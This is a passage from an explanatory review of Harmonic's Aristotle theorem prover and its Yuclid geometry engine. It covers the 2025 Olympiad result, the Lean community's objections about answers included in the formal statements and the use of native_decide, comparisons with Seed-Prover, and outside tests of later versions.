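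Another change lets Yuclid prove more as well as run faster. The original AlphaGeometry couldn't use the Pythagorean theorem, as Sicca and colleagues noted when they added it to Newclid. The theorem involves squares of lengths, so it isn't a linear equation in the lengths or their logarithms. Yuclid therefore keeps a separate table of equations in squared lengths, where a more general fact is also linear:

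AB ⊥ CD if and only if AC² + BD² = AD² + BC².

For example, if A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0), C = (1, 2) and D = (1, −3), then AB is horizontal and CD is vertical, so they are perpendicular. The left side, AC² + BD², is 5 + 18 = 23, and the right side, AD² + BC², is 10 + 13 = 23. If D moves to (2, −3), the lines are no longer perpendicular, and the two sides become 18 and 26. The rule works because the left side minus the right side is always twice the dot product of the vectors from A to B and from D to C, which is zero exactly when the lines are perpendicular. When C and A are the same point, the rule becomes the Pythagorean theorem, BD² = AD² + AB².

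The same equation can replace an auxiliary point. In the altitude problem, the two known right angles give

AC² + BD² = AD² + BC² and AB² + CD² = AD² + BC².

The right sides are the same, so AC² + BD² = AB² + CD², which is the condition for AD ⊥ BC. This proof is pure linear algebra and doesn't use E.

To further reduce the need for extra points, Harmonic searched its first batch of synthetic problems for those with at most four points that had needed auxiliary constructions, and turned several of them into rules. It also tried adding the law of sines, which relates a triangle's sides to the sines of its angles. This let the engine solve one more problem from AlphaGeometry's test set but made it about ten times slower, so Harmonic recommends leaving it off.

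### How much the speed and the trained model matter

Achim and colleagues report that Yuclid is up to 500 times faster than the first AlphaGeometry engine. On AG-30, a set of 30 Olympiad problems that Trinh and colleagues assembled, it solved 17 and ran out of deductions on the rest in about 0.4 seconds on a single processor core, excluding the time to draw the diagrams. Chervonyi and colleagues measured a speedup of more than 300 times for their own engine, averaged over 25 harder problems. The two figures don't show which engine is faster, because one is a maximum and the other an average, and they come from different tests.

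Speed matters because the solver has to rerun the engine for every set of auxiliary points it tries. With a fast enough engine, even poor suggestions can work. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, built an engine about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and added points at random, without a neural network. They then tried simple heuristics that favor points with a special position in the diagram, such as a midpoint that happens to lie on an existing circle. Results on the 30 problems were as follows:

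| Solver | Source of auxiliary points | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's DD/AR | None | 14 |
| Yuclid | None | 17 |
| AlphaGeometry's DD/AR | Fixed human-designed rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | Trained language model | 25 |
| Duan and colleagues | Random choice | 25 |
| Duan and colleagues | Heuristics based on the diagram | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Several language models | 30 |

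Duan and colleagues found an error in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs, which would reduce its total to 24. The engines differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the suggestions, but it does show that a solver can do very well on these problems without a trained model. The problems are fairly easy by Olympiad standards, with an average difficulty of 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.47 for a larger set of 409 that Duan and colleagues compiled. A trained model may help more on harder problems, where a proof can depend on several well-chosen points. Harmonic hasn't published a comparison of its model with random or heuristic suggestions, so it is unclear how much the model adds to Yuclid.

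## The 2025 Olympiad result and how well it holds up

Harmonic ran Aristotle on the 2025 Olympiad problems at a very large scale, using a model of more than 200 billion parameters, many parallel lemma runs and test-time training. At the peak, according to Harmonic's engineers, Lean code was running on nearly 500,000 CPUs at 95–100% utilization. When a cloud region ran short of CPUs, the engineers moved the work to another region.

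Aristotle solved Problems 1 to 5. It failed to solve Problem 6, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. The other AI systems with gold-level results also failed to solve it.

### What the proofs look like

Problem 1 is about lines that together cover a triangular array of points. Human solutions typically use the fact that a line can cross at most two sides of a triangle, which is obvious from a picture but awkward to justify in Lean. Aristotle instead found a more algebraic proof based on derangements, which are permutations that leave nothing in its original place.

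Problem 3 concerns functions f on the positive integers for which f(a) always divides b^a − f(b)^f(a). Aristotle defined a set that the problem doesn't mention, the primes p with f(p) > 1, and used it in several lemmas.

Problem 5 is a game in which Alice and Bazza take turns choosing non-negative numbers. On turn n, Alice must keep the sum of all the numbers so far at or below λn, and Bazza must keep the sum of their squares at or below n. A player who can't move loses. Aristotle introduced the function

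f(k) = k√2 / (2k − 1).

If λ exceeds f(k), Alice is sure to win by choosing zero until her kth turn and then taking the largest number allowed. As k grows, f(k) falls toward 1/√2, so Alice can win whenever λ is greater than 1/√2. Aristotle proved this limit with filters, an abstract tool that Mathlib uses to define limits and most undergraduates never learn.

The proofs are long: Justin Asher measured about 96,000 characters for Problem 1 and 98,000 for Problem 5, in an online discussion that Meiburg, a member of the Aristotle team, started on the day of the announcement. The longest earlier Lean solution to an Olympiad problem that Asher found had 47,000. Joseph Myers, who wrote the two longest solutions in Mathlib's archive, pointed out that his solutions had become shorter during review and that he had moved their more general lemmas into Mathlib itself. He also found Harmonic's proofs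 much more readable than AlphaProof's from 2024.

### The Lean community's objections

Myers first asked whether Harmonic had given Aristotle the problems in "easy mode", with the answers included. All four problems that Aristotle proved in Lean ask for an unknown, and their formal statements did include the correct answers. Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, replied that a separate system had proposed the answers and that the prover received only the final answer.

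This is a good reply about the overall result, because a machine still found the answers. But the Lean prover had an easier task than the contestants, and Harmonic has disclosed very little about the system that found the answers. Achim and colleagues don't say how many candidates it proposed for each problem, or how they eliminated the wrong ones. Emily Riehl asked in the discussion whether this system had written the whole formal statement or only the answer, and how long everything had taken. Harmonic later explained in the technical report that people wrote the statements by hand, but it hasn't said how long everything took.

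Another objection was that Harmonic had written its own Lean statements of the problems. Two correct translations of a problem can differ in how hard they are to prove, so a common version would make AI systems easier to compare. Achim replied that there was no official AI competition and therefore no official Lean version. Myers believed the IMO had been ready to supply one. The chief coordinator had asked him about it at the start of the event. A few days later, the organizers concluded that all the AI teams wanted the problems only in English.

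Bhavik Mehta found two problems in Harmonic's repository. The theorems in the statement-only files didn't match those in the solution files, so anyone checking the July 2025 release had to read the statements in the solution files to see what Aristotle had proved. The usual build command also skipped the solution files, so they had to be run separately.

The longest argument was about `native_decide`, the tactic that relies on compiled code. Martin Dvořák noticed that the proof of Problem 3 and both published proofs of Problem 4 used the extra axiom that comes with it. Meiburg counted the uses:

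| Proof | Uses | What the compiled code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 3 | 1 | The exponent of 2 in the number 8 is 3 |
| Problem 4, first proof | 4 | The set {1, 2, 3} has at least three elements (1 use); facts that involve sorting a finite set (3 uses) |
| Problem 4, second proof | 11 | Exponents of primes in particular numbers (10 uses); a factorization (1 use) |

These are small, routine calculations. Lean's kernel can easily check the claim about {1, 2, 3} by itself, but it can't evaluate the others directly because their functions use a form of recursion that it can't unfold. Proving those without `native_decide` would need extra steps.

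Kim Morrison reviewed all the uses and found them correct, but called it "scary" that in two cases the compiled code hits an error and continues with a default value. Mehta and Myers traced this to Harmonic's statement of Problem 4, which picks elements from a list with an operation that returns a default if the element doesn't exist. The claims are still true, because Lean defines the operation that way.

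Achim defended the tactic as very powerful. He said Harmonic rarely finds correctness bugs in it, reports any it finds, and could turn it off with little loss in performance. If so, Harmonic could have settled the question by rerunning Problems 3 and 4 without the tactic.

Myers considers a proof that needs this kind of manual review informal. He counts a solution as formal only if it depends on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. His standard also rules out the geometry solution to Problem 2, so by that standard only Problems 1 and 5 have fully formal solutions.

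Harmonic's rule is looser, since it excludes only unsound axioms and makes an exception for geometry. Myers's standard is the better test of Harmonic's claim that nobody needs to check the proofs, because Morrison had to check some of them. But Myers's standard gives little reason to doubt that the proofs are correct.

### What Harmonic left out

Myers also asked Harmonic to promise to disclose which other problems its AI had tried and failed to solve if it solved an open problem. Andy Jiang thought this would only make the achievement look less impressive. David Michael Roberts disagreed, arguing that customers would want to know if a solution took a hundred attempts on the biggest computing clusters. Achim's reply didn't address the request.

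The technical report has similar gaps. Achim and colleagues give no running times, costs or numbers of attempts for the Olympiad problems. They cite four standard collections of theorem-proving problems but report no score for Aristotle on any of them. Their only benchmark result is for the geometry engine, Yuclid. They also don't test the system with one component removed, so readers can't tell how much the lemmas, the disproofs or the retraining contributed.

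Harmonic's technical report lists "favorable scaling" as one of its main contributions. Supporting that claim would require showing how the number of solved problems grows with computation, but the report includes no such curve. The Olympiad run shows that a very large amount of computation was enough to solve five problems. It doesn't show how many half as much would have solved, or whether twice as much would have helped with the sixth.

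The Olympiad score is also no substitute for a benchmark. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. Systems of quite different strength could therefore all have solved five. The contest has since become even easier for AI. In July 2026, AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores on that year's problems.

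### Whether step-by-step search is necessary

Like Aristotle, ByteDance's Seed-Prover proves theorems in Lean and uses a separate geometry engine, but it has no tree search. In Chen, Gu and colleagues' *Seed-Prover* (2025), a language model writes a complete file with lemmas first and the main theorem last. Lean checks the file, and the model revises it using the error messages, the lemmas already proved and its own summary of the attempt.

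In its lightest setting, Seed-Prover makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each up to 8 to 16 times. This was enough to solve a 2022 Olympiad problem that otherwise took up to 8,192 independent attempts. For the hardest problems, it first proposes about 5,000 conjectures and tries to prove or disprove each one. After days of work it has several thousand proved facts, and it uses a few hundred of the best in the final proof. Aristotle's lemmas come from a plan for a proof, but Seed-Prover's conjectures can be any property of the problem that looks useful, so it can make progress before it has a plan.

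ByteDance took part in the 2025 Olympiad by invitation and had to submit its proofs by July 18. By then Seed-Prover had solved Problems 2 to 5 and part of Problem 1, for a silver-level score of 30 points. The rest of Problem 1 took four more days of search, according to the company's research team, ByteDance Seed (2025). The team announced all five proofs on July 23.

Achim and colleagues write that Aristotle and Seed-Prover reached gold level at the same time. Seed-Prover reached it only after the deadline, and Harmonic hasn't said when Aristotle finished. The missing finish time also makes it hard to assess Harmonic's claim, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025), that Aristotle was the first AI system to formally verify all its solutions. ByteDance announced Seed-Prover's five proofs five days before Harmonic announced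 its own result.

Although Seed-Prover finished late, it proved the same five problems, so step-by-step search isn't necessary for them. A later version, which writes and checks proofs as an agent, took only 16.5 hours to prove all five, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5*. Aristotle's search may still save computation or help with other problems, but showing this would require a comparison with equal resources.

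Achim and colleagues conclude from the similarities that splitting problems into smaller ones in natural language, combined with reinforcement learning on feedback from Lean, is crucial for advanced formal reasoning. This is plausible, but two successes with the same methods don't prove that the methods are essential.

Chen and colleagues also report results on larger problem sets, which are missing for Aristotle. Seed-Prover proved 121 of 155 past Olympiad problems and 331 of 657 problems from the Putnam, a university competition. It proved only 30 of 100 problems in a combinatorics collection, a weakness that is not apparent from the 2025 Olympiad score alone.

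### Contributions to Mathlib

During training, Aristotle proved several known theorems that were missing from Mathlib. They included Niven's theorem (if an angle is a rational number of degrees and its sine is rational, the sine must be 0, ±1/2 or ±1) and the Gauss–Lucas theorem (the roots of a polynomial's derivative lie within the smallest convex region containing the polynomial's roots). Aristotle also proved lemmas for two research projects in Lean, one in combinatorics and one in quantum information.

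These proofs and the errors that the 2025 system found in Tao's textbook show that it could do useful work outside competitions. We can't tell how often it could, because Harmonic chose the examples and didn't report the failures.

### How later versions did in outside tests

People outside Harmonic have since tested newer versions of Aristotle. Their results can't confirm or refute claims about the 2025 system, but they include failures and running times.

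Ilin (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, used Aristotle for a new theorem about electrically charged gas. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the Lean project, and a script sent individual statements to Aristotle. The 220 submissions in March 2026 turned out as follows:

| Outcome | Submissions | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 111 | 9 minutes |
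| Disproved | 28 | 29 minutes |
| Returned with `sorry` | 66 | 5.6 hours |
| Failed | 15 | Not given |

Ilin considered the disproofs arguably more valuable than the proofs because they exposed missing assumptions and false estimates early. Ilin chose statements to suit the project, and corrected and resubmitted them, so the success rate isn't a benchmark score.

Aristotle couldn't prevent a mistake in the statement of the project's main theorem. Every proof had passed Lean's checks, but after Ilin announced the result, the mathematician Sébastien Gouëzel noticed that the theorem required certain functions to be analytic, a much stronger condition than the intended smoothness. Ilin then weakened the assumption, which made the theorem more general.

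A more controlled test came in May 2026. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAM-Bench*, gave Aristotle and another proving system, M2F, the same 200 random exercises in optimization and numerical mathematics. They accepted a solution only if it arrived within eight hours, compiled on their own machine, left the original statement unchanged and contained no `sorry`. The table gives the number solved out of the number of runs that took each length of time:

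| Running time | Aristotle | M2F |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 37 of 39 | 102 of 107 |
| 30–60 minutes | 35 of 42 | 17 of 17 |
| 1–2 hours | 26 of 35 | 15 of 18 |
| 2–4 hours | 18 of 32 | 8 of 12 |
| 4–8 hours | 9 of 26 | 1 of 4 |
| Over 8 hours | 0 of 26 | 0 of 42 |
| All runs | 125 of 200 | 143 of 200 |

Aristotle solved 62.5% of the exercises and M2F solved 71.5%. M2F was also much faster on most of those it solved, although the times depend partly on how much hardware each team uses. Long and colleagues examined Aristotle's 75 failures and found that 52 involved trouble breaking down or managing a long proof. Missing or misused library results contributed to 38, and some failures had several causes.

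*Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (Lau, 2026) describes one such failure in detail. The problem, from the 2009 Olympiad, is to show that a grasshopper making n jumps of different lengths can order them to avoid all n − 1 forbidden points. After about eight hours, Aristotle had proved four lemmas about swapping neighboring jumps, but the proof of the main theorem was still a `sorry`. Its summary correctly identified the missing step, which was to show that the swaps lead to at least n different forbidden points, a contradiction. This was a single attempt at a notoriously hard problem, on which contestants averaged 0.168 points out of seven.

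Aristotle has completed some longer arguments. Ilin lists a 1,400-line formalization of a new result in combinatorics, for which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 supplied the informal proof. But *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) reported that Aristotle had failed to formalize two research papers in number theory after tens of hours.

Their own system, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, formalized all seven target theorems and proved 258 lemmas and theorems along the way. They designed it for long papers, so the comparison favors it. One agent turns the paper into a network of Lean statements, another checks the main statements against the originals, and others prove the pieces in parallel. If a piece turns out to be false or badly stated, another agent repairs that part of the network and keeps the finished proofs elsewhere.
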